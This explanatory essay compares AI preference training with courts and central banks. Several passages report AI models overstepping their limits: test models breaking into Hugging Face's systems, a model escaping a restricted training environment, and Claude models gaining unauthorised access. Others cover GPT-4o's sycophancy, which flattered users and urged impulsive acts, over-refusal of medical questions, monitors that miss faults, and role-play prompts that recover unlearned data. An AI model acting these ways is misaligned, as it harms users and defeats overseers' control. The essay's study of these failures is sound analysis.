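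Automated monitors can shorten the delay. Under the system described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. But it checks for things like data theft and unauthorised access, so it wouldn't detect a judge model that scored refusals too highly.

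Verdicts in training usually take much longer to affect the public. A rate rise reaches some borrowers almost immediately, whereas a change to a model's weights affects no user until the company releases the model, often months later. By this measure, training can be slower than central banking, and a developer has time to test the resulting model. Models that can use tools are an exception, because they can affect outsiders while still in training or under test. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

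### Decisions in a hurry

Public bodies sometimes act quickly too. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a full percentage point without waiting for the meeting scheduled for that week. In September 2022 the Bank of England began buying government bonds on the same day it announced the purchases, because their falling prices threatened pension funds. American agencies can skip the comment period when they have good cause.

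Few people think these decisions were illegitimate because they were fast, but outsiders could examine each one afterwards. The Federal Reserve's statement recorded that one member, Loretta Mester, had voted for a smaller cut, and the committee published its minutes about three weeks later. A deputy governor of the Bank of England soon explained the bond purchases in a letter to a parliamentary committee. If an agency claims good cause, a court can reject the claim.

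Speed alone therefore doesn't distinguish training from public decision-making. Public bodies treat haste as an exception they have to justify, while a training run changes the weights at full speed throughout and nobody later reviews the individual scores. A developer could narrow this gap without slowing the run by storing the scores and having people review a sample of them before release.

### The pauses of 2026

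If training had to be fast, developers would be unable to stop it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of it in 2026.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced this on 18 August. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

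The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models no longer had internet access.

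Anthropic's pause was narrower, suspending its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is a practice task and the rule for scoring it. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations, and another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape. By 31 August most training had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

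Anthropic had also slowed down in April, before any of these incidents. Its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so it froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as tasks that the model could cheat on, and readmitted them only after repairs. This is the closest that training has come to a regulator's timetable, because people checked each scoring rule before it was used to make thousands of judgments. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

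In every case the company made the decision itself, and neither company's August post identified the people responsible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that an internal safety group may review the company's risk judgments and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders had little part in the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, said they had not verified its repairs to weaknesses they had found earlier in the year.

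The public also had trouble finding out what was happening. In mid-August Anthropic held that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had suspended part of the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

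### Why a promise to slow down is hard to keep

In February 2026, six months before these announcements, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The new policy includes a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls them "no hard commitments".

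Anthropic slowed down despite competition, so pausing was still possible, but nobody could have relied on it to do so. A developer that promises to pause has a reason to break the promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Tucker's case for independent central banks starts from the same problem of commitment. However, a central bank cannot rewrite the law that makes it independent, whereas Anthropic wrote its own pledge and could remove it.

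Public bodies are also slow partly because delay does them little harm. An agency can spend 60 days collecting comments without losing its powers to a faster agency, but a developer that spends 60 days checking its scoring rules may lose customers. OpenAI admitted that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It later added that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each developer thus chooses its own pace of training, but what it loses by slowing down depends on what the others do.

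Even so, Anthropic has since gone further on its own. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve alignment and better protect its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a trial rule under which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. He wants the law to require a similar wait of about 60 to 90 days from all leading developers, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A legal requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, at least among companies under the same law.

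Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He may be right about the most dangerous risks, but checking a model's scoring rules and a sample of its verdicts is a much smaller job. Anthropic overhauled its environments in about a month, and 60 to 90 days is longer than most American agencies give the public to comment on a rule.

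## What is lost when verdicts become model weights

A developer that stores its raters' verdicts can read any one of them, but it can't read individual verdicts in the finished model's weights. Following a few verdicts through the arithmetic is the easiest way to see what is lost in this compression.

### From verdicts to behaviour

Most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality, its reward, and that raters tend to prefer the answer with more of it. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

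*P*(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where exp(−*d*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*d*. This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

A further round of training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A model that pursued the score alone would end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this round. Training tries to maximise

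average reward − *β* × divergence from the reference model

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved. The developer chooses *β*, the penalty weight, and a small *β* lets the model move a long way. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the best possible solution, which for two answers comes to

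odds of A against B = reference model's odds × exp(*d* / *β*)

Suppose 100 raters compare the two ibuprofen answers, and 60 prefer A, the frank one. The reward gap that fits these verdicts is ln(60/40) = 0.405. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and *β* is 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98.3% of the time.

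If a reviewer overturns one of the 60 verdicts, the gap falls to ln(59/41) = 0.364, and the model still gives answer A about 97.4% of the time. A court that reverses a conviction frees the defendant, but this reversal changes the answer for almost no users.

A single verdict does have some effect. Answer B's share rises by half, from 1.7% to 2.6%, so if a million people asked the question, about 8,500 more of them would get B, though nobody could say which ones. One verdict also counts for more when raters are evenly divided. With 100 raters, the 51st vote for A raises A's share from 50% to 60%, but with 1,000 raters, the 501st vote raises it only to 51%.

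Other people's choices can matter far more than a rater's:

| Change to the example | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| One rater switches to B | 97.4% |
| The developer sets *β* at 0.5 | 69.2% |
| The developer sets *β* at 1 | 60.0% |
| The reference model favours B by 9 to 1 | 86.5% |
| The reference model favours B by 99 to 1 | 36.8% |

In the last row, an earlier model's habits outweigh a clear majority of raters. This is plausible, because when Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small language models, the reference model very often favoured one answer almost completely. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because an answer's probability shrinks with every word, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities. The table also gives some support to those who would count only the decisions made at the top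 of a company, since whoever sets *β* has more influence on the result than any rater.

The example is simpler than real training, where developers rarely ask 100 people about the same pair. Anthropic's published preference data has one verdict for each pair. If the formula were fitted to a single verdict for A alone, the best fit would give A an infinite lead. The scores stay finite mostly because the same weights also score every other pair. The reward for a frank answer about ibuprofen therefore depends partly on what other raters thought of answers about sprained ankles and sleeping tablets.

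### What disappears

The reason for a verdict disappears first, because the formula uses only the winner of each pair. If one rater prefers the frank ibuprofen answer because it is accurate and another because it is longer, their verdicts have the same effect. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements showing that the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons in public datasets, and that reward models turned this mild tendency into a strong link between length and score, although no rater had decided that longer answers are better.

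Some verdicts may have had no reason behind them. When Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which annotators had rated the same or equivalent content inconsistently, they attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion and only one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The formula gives a rating made without a real opinion the same weight as any other.

Model weights also don't show whose verdicts shaped them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons produces a single score that depends on who judged which pairs and how the developer combined the results, rather than a neutral "human preference". A rater who judges 5,000 pairs has more influence than one who judges 50, though perhaps nobody intended this.

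The loss of dissent is more complicated because it depends partly on the training method. In the example, 40 of 100 raters preferred B, but the model almost never gives it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and show that, without any penalty, a 51–49 split would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that in theory the model's answers would match a 60–40 split among raters. It reduced the mismatch by 29% on one small model and 41% on another.

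But it isn't obvious that a model should reproduce the split. If 40% of raters would refuse to discuss ibuprofen, refusing 40% of people at random seems worse than following the majority. Committees follow the majority too, and a central bank sets one interest rate even when its members disagree. But the outvoted members' disagreement is on the public record, which others can cite when the majority turns out to be wrong, and a model's weights contain no such record.

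Finally, a verdict is no longer limited to the case the rater judged. A verdict on one pair of answers about ibuprofen, for example, slightly changes what the model tells a parent about paracetamol. A judge's ruling can also affect later cases, as precedent, but a lawyer in a later case can read the ruling and argue that the facts are different, whereas the parent has no ruling to read.

A jury's general verdict lacks most of the same things, but it binds only one case. If the jurors reasoned badly, the harm is limited to the people in that case, whereas a bad habit among raters can affect anyone who later asks the model a similar question. The comparison with juries is therefore a good response to the complaint that raters don't explain themselves, but not to the complaint that their verdicts spread.

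Compressing verdicts into model weights breaks the connection between each decision and its consequences. A developer can still preserve the separate decisions by keeping every verdict on file, with the rater's identity, the date and a reason, but the file alone can't restore that connection.

### How often raters depart from principles

Losing the individual verdicts would hardly matter if written principles settled nearly all of them, because the public could read the principles instead. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the principles leave undecided.

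They took 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for AI with public input. These include being as helpful as possible, causing no harm, and not appearing to give official professional advice, which would favor different answers to the ibuprofen question. They applied the principles to 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's published data and 16,422 pairs from a safety dataset made at Peking University. For each pair and each principle, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better, and allowed it to choose neither. They call GPT-4o the "oracle" because the method treats its answers as correct.

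Each pair then falls into one of three classes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In cases of consensus raters supposedly need no discretion, so Buyl and colleagues describe a verdict against the consensus as arbitrary.

One prompt in the Anthropic data asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The rater preferred a reply that asked how belief in God might be good for the friend. GPT-4o labeled this reply as better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm. It labeled the rejected reply, which asked how the user wanted to go about it, as more helpful and more obedient. Such conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

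In the Anthropic data, human raters contradicted a consensus in 28.9% of the cases where one existed. In the Peking University data, they did so in 14.4% of cases when choosing the better answer overall, 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one and 14.0% when choosing the safer one.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets these contradictions as raters misreading or ignoring the text, so that the principles applied in practice differ from the written ones. That goes too far for these datasets, because the raters weren't working from this text. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, and Buyl and colleagues chose the 21 principles themselves and applied them to the verdicts years later.

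The definition of consensus is also broad. If one principle favours an answer and the other 20 are irrelevant, that counts as a consensus, and a rater who thinks the one principle is trivial counts as arbitrary.

Using GPT-4o as the oracle also makes the 28.9% harder to interpret. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, which shows only that its judgments are consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted the consensus in 7% to 9% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 8% to 16%. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an answer violates even one principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can require discretion, and that relying on GPT-4o may favour its outlook over human values. The 28.9% therefore combines careless verdicts, mistakes by GPT-4o and reasonable disagreement about which principles matter. It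 is better evidence that a list of principles doesn't determine raters' verdicts than that raters behave badly.

### Whether the model inherits the raters' priorities

Buyl and colleagues also asked which principles take priority when they conflict. They counted how often each annotator, human or model, sided with one principle over another, then used the counts to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players from game results. In the Anthropic data, the raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This is roughly what one would expect from data about avoiding harm.

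The table gives the share of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order to the human raters. Identical rankings would score 0%, unrelated rankings about 50% and exactly reversed rankings 100%.

| Model | Anthropic data | Peking University data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before training with the reward model | 69.0% | 51.3% |
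| Llama-3 8B afterwards | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B before training with the reward model | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B afterwards | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models tracked human priorities fairly well, but the language models trained against them did not. In all four comparisons, the language model ended slightly further from the human ranking than it started, although the differences are within the margin of error.

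If this result holds generally, it is harder to attribute a model's behaviour to its overseers. The raters would have exercised their discretion and the reward model would have learned it, but the finished model would have settled conflicts in some other way that nobody chose. Public administration has a milder version of this problem when front-line staff ignore their instructions, but there a manager can ask them why.

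There are two reasons for caution. The training runs were small, lasting one or two days on four processors, and may not have changed the models much. More seriously, Buyl and colleagues tested the models by asking them which of two answers was better, whereas training had rewarded them for writing good answers. A model could learn to write what raters like and still be a poor judge of answers it didn't write. A fairer test would compare each model's answers before and after training.

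Buyl and colleagues draw their own comparison with the courts. Judges and annotators both apply broad principles to new situations, balance consistency against flexibility, and settle conflicts between principles. But they list three differences:

- **Scale and granularity:** judges make high-stakes decisions about particular events, while annotators make countless small choices that go unnoticed and add up.
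- **Translation:** human judges exercise judicial discretion themselves, while in training it passes between annotators, algorithms and developers, and may change on the way.
- **Review:** precedent develops slowly enough for later courts to correct it, while a deployed model repeats its way of resolving conflicts across millions of conversations.

They compare the current process to a "kangaroo court" and call for developers to publish measurements of discretion. The comparison seems too harsh, since much of the 28.9% may come from the method. But AI training does differ from judging in that verdicts have to be translated into model weights, and this difference doesn't depend on scale or speed. Even ten slow, careful verdicts would have to pass through a reward model before they affected anyone.

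### Tracing behaviour back to verdicts

Suppose a released model keeps refusing simple questions about painkillers, and the developer wants to find the verdicts responsible. The obvious method is to remove each verdict in turn, retrain the model and see what changes. This requires training one more model than there are verdicts, according to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). For Meta's *Llama 2* comparisons, that would be over 1.4 million models.

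Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They calculate how a result would change if training gave one verdict slightly more weight. The developer first needs a test set of verdicts that it trusts. The influence of verdict *i* on the reward model's error on that test set is then

influence = −(∇*L*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*ᵢ

Here ∇*ℓ*ᵢ is the direction in which the reward model's error on verdict *i* grows fastest. The formula has a minus sign because training on that verdict moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇*L* is the direction in which the error on the test set grows fastest, and *H* describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. A positive result means that giving the verdict more weight would make the reward model worse on the test set, so the verdict is worth rechecking.

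*H* is far too large to compute directly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, approximated it for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, using 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another, then checked whether influence scores could find the flipped labels.

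The scores were useful but far from perfect. Given a random pair of one corrupted and one clean verdict, the method ranked the corrupted one as more harmful 80% of the time when the corruption involved length and 71% when it involved flattery. Guessing would reach 50%, and the other scoring methods tested reached about 60%.

Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original data, without planting errors. People checked the 100 verdicts with the most harmful scores on a test set that favoured concise answers. They judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. An auditor with a fixed budget would find more than three times as many mistakes by following the scores. But the checkers judged 38 of the flagged verdicts to be correct and 15 to be ties, so a developer that penalised raters based on these scores would treat many of them unfairly.

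Another experiment used influence scores to correct the habits of a simulated rater, who judged 8,218 pairs. A more skilled simulated expert could judge only 432. The scores identified which of the rater's verdicts departed most from the expert's approach, and adjusting for them raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. This resembles an appeal court guiding a lower court through a few well-chosen cases, but both raters were formulas, and real people would probably be harder to retrain.

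The results depend on the test set. When Min and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. More importantly, somebody has to decide which verdicts belong in it. The scores will flag raters who preferred refusals if the test set rewards frank medical answers, and raters who preferred frank answers if it rewards caution. Influence functions can find the verdicts that pull a model away from a standard, but they can't show whether the standard is right. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had much the same problem when it chose its own definition of error.

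Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Min and colleagues took about 11 hours to process 100,000 verdicts and another 92 seconds to compute the scores. At that rate, a set the size of Meta's would take about a week. They warn that the error may grow with the size of the model, and nobody can check the estimates against exact values for a large model. Much of the other work is on an even smaller scale. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used only about 8,500 comparisons of very short summaries to save computing power.

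Wang and colleagues later used a closely related measure to try to reduce a reward model's bias toward long and heavily formatted answers. The model had nine billion parameters and was trained on 74,508 preference pairs. They estimated how each pair contributed to the bias, adjusted how much each pair counted in training, and trained the model again. In tests where the worse answer was the longer or more elaborate one, the retrained model chose correctly 56.6% of the time, up from 42.4%.

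The change also made the model much worse at recognising when a safety-related question deserved an answer rather than a refusal. On the easiest of these tests, its accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred to a short refusal, and confirmed this with further training runs. The explanation makes sense, because training against long answers also weakens the lesson that answering can be better than refusing. The same kind of fault would make a model refuse the ibuprofen question.

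This is real traceability, though to a class of verdicts rather than an individual one, and for many purposes that is enough. A health ministry that wants to know why a model refuses questions about medicines doesn't need the name of one rater. If it learned that a particular kind of comparison caused the problem, it would know what to ask the developer to fix. The weights that Wang and colleagues calculated on the nine-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the two-billion and 27-billion versions, and partly worked on a model from a different family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the verdicts themselves.

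The same project shows how little an individual verdict matters. The method gave about 5% of the pairs a negative weight, and Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs. This reversed nearly 4,000 verdicts without anyone reconsidering any of them. It was an ordinary technical step, though it would cause a scandal if a court did it.

Most of this work traces verdicts only as far as the reward model, where Buyl and colleagues found that human priorities survive fairly well. Tracing them from the reward model to the language model is harder. Some developers avoid that step by using direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the verdicts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a model trained this way, OLMo 2 7B. It ranks all 378,341 of the model's preference pairs by how much they contribute to its tendency to comply with harmful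 requests when the user adds a distraction. It then tests the ranking by changing the data and retraining the model. Ranking every pair cost between $30 and $500, depending on the method.

At those prices, a large developer could routinely investigate which verdicts led to the behaviour in a complaint. Outsiders usually couldn't, even with the money, because they would need the verdicts, the training code and intermediate copies of the model. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open ones released with all three. For nearly every other model, the public has to rely on the developer's account of which verdicts produced the model's behaviour.

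## Which training decisions can be undone

A developer that has traced a model's bad habit to a class of verdicts still has to remove the habit. How hard that is depends on what the developer wants to undo, and the word "irreversible" covers at least five different cases.

| What someone wants to undo | Who can do it | Cost and speed | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict | The developer | Seconds to delete it from the data, but a new training run to remove its influence exactly | Completely, after the new run |
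| A rule in the specification | The developer | Minutes to edit the text, but further training to change the model | Completely on paper, often only partly in behaviour |
| A model version | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer | About a day, if the old version still exists | Almost completely for future answers |
| A public release of weights | Nobody | The developer can take down its own copy at once | Hardly at all |
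| Effects already caused in the world | Nobody fully, though a developer or a court may compensate people | Often months or years | Rarely |

### What the ability to reverse is worth

Suppose a developer is considering a change that would make its model franker about medicines. The change has a 70% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 30% chance of doing harm worth 30. If the developer could never undo it, its expected value would be

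0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

and the developer should leave the model alone. But if it could notice the harm and reverse the change early enough to cut the loss to 5, the value would be

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = +5.5

The odds are the same in both cases, so the change is worth making only because the developer can take it back.

This kind of reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. Because preserved land can still be developed later but development can't be undone, preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty,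 irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

In the example, a developer with a perfect test would know in advance whether the change was good or bad and would go ahead only if it was good, which is worth 7 on average. If the change is irreversible, the developer's best choice without the test is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the test adds up to 7. If the change is reversible, going ahead untested is already worth 5.5, so the test adds at most 1.5. A developer should therefore accept much more delay and expense to test a change it can't undo than one it can.

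This assumes that somebody notices the harm. If the developer has a probability *q* of noticing in time, the value of the reversible change is −2 + 7.5*q*, which is positive only if *q* is above about 27%. Faults can take anywhere from days to months to notice.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a whole version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which it began releasing on 24 April, turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode fairly frankly.

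OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which rate answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

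Before release, a few expert testers thought OpenAI's updated model felt slightly off, but it did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so users had the old model back about five days after the release began.

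Changing the specification would not have helped, because OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy and the model had learned to flatter people anyway. A legislature that repeals a bad law can expect officials to stop enforcing it, but editing a specification does not change a model's behavior until the developer also changes the training or the system prompt.

Restoring an old version is also imprecise. OpenAI combines many small adjustments into each update, so going back presumably removed the improvements along with the flattery. The old version also had faults, and people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

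The rollback could not undo the effects of conversations people had already had. According to OpenAI, the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million. If one in a million of them had left a job or stopped a medicine because the model encouraged it, that would be 500 people. American carmakers have to write to the owners of recalled cars, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting anyone who had received bad advice.

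### Unlearning

Going back to an old version works only if a good one exists. If every version learned from the same faulty verdicts, the developer has to remove their influence another way. It could delete the verdicts and train again, but *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls retraining a language model prohibitively costly. (Retraining to remove a single verdict would also be nearly pointless, since one verdict changes so few answers.) Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

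Xu and colleagues tested whether unlearning removes the data's influence by making models unlearn particular texts and then briefly retraining them. On a model with six billion parameters, unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted texts by as much as 21 percentage points. After one round of retraining on those texts, accuracy returned to about 77% with two of the six unlearning methods, close to the original 78.9%. Retraining on unrelated text also restored what the models had supposedly forgotten, but more slowly.

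They sort the possible results by whether the model also loses knowledge it should keep and whether brief retraining restores what it lost. Ideally, the model permanently loses only the targeted material, but they found just one case that seemed to qualify. Repeated unlearning was riskier. After a long series of removal requests, a model's overall performance could collapse, sometimes permanently. A developer that tried to remove overturned verdicts one at a time might ruin the model before removing many of them.

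Manipulative prompts can recover unlearned material without retraining. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small model facts about 200 fictitious authors and then had it unlearn two of them. Several unlearning methods worked very well by the standard measure. A second model then wrote manipulative prompts, such as requests to play a role, and revised them when they failed. These prompts drew out some of the forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing. The figures may be somewhat high, because a response needed a leakage score of only 0.2 to count, and human checkers agreed with the automated decision in seven cases out of ten. Ordinary questions in seven other languages recovered very little.

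*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Newer methods may do better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods change the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. Their method targets minor patterns, and they report that it resisted retraining substantially better on three datasets.

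These tests set a higher standard than most overturned verdicts would need. Someone who wants a model to forget how to make a poison has to worry about determined attackers, but hardly anybody will craft a manipulative prompt to make a model refuse the ibuprofen question. A developer that wants to stop that refusal only needs to keep it hidden from ordinary users. The more relevant danger is that later training on something else could bring the habit back by accident, as it did with the forgotten texts.

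### Whether further training removes a habit

Developers usually fix bad behaviour by training the model on examples of good behaviour. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure computer code also makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers misaligned and studies how well the usual fix works on them.

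In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The misalignment seemed almost gone, but the rate rose to 25% when the system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code. Another version was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. It responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

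In these cases, training had limited the habit to situations that resembled the bad examples, so a safety test that never mentions fish would miss it.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost vanished from the standard tests, and with the coding prompt the rate was only 0.41%. That was still ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o scored zero. The researchers say this creates false confidence, which is fair if a developer relies on the standard tests. But the reduction was also large. The experiment was small and artificial, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that further training removes most of a habit and makes some of what remains harder to detect.

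Training can also change a model's priorities on a large scale. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) compared two versions of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The base version was trained only to continue text, while the other was also trained to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Park gave both versions eight business decisions, such as how a firm should cut its costs, and asked them to rank the claims of five groups.

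The base model ranked shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After instruction training, those figures were 28% and 42%. Training changed which group most often came first, but the rankings were barely more even-handed overall. Park's measure of how far a ranking departs from treating all five groups equally fell only from 0.316 to 0.300.

This is evidence against the idea that whatever a model learns first is fixed, but it doesn't show whether the old ranking could return. The base model also sometimes failed to give a usable answer, and Park kept asking until it had given 50 usable answers for each decision, so the model's 69% may be weaker evidence of settled priorities than it seems.

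Park's other experiment tested whether pressure could change a model's priorities. The models chose between two options in 20 dilemmas, such as whether a food company should halt production when contamination was rising but still legal. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. Where the base model had at first favoured the more cautious or ethical option, pressure changed its majority answer in 67% of cases. The figure was 9% for the instruction-trained Llama, 25% for a small OpenAI model and under 2% for a small Claude model. Many people would welcome a model that resists shareholder pressure to keep a contaminated factory running, but this resistance also means that a company using the model can do little about priorities it disagrees with, however it words its requests. Park therefore advises companies to treat the choice of a supplier, and each update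 to its model, as a governance decision.

### How old verdicts reach new models

Developers replace their models often, so one might expect old mistakes to disappear with them. OpenAI's trouble with goblins shows why they may not.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem worrying at first, but the next few models mentioned goblins even more, so the company investigated. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the results. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

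The habit then spread to answers where nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own writing strengthened it. Developers often train a model on good answers from earlier models, and some of those answers now mentioned goblins. The next model learned to mention them more, and its answers could become training examples too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

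OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

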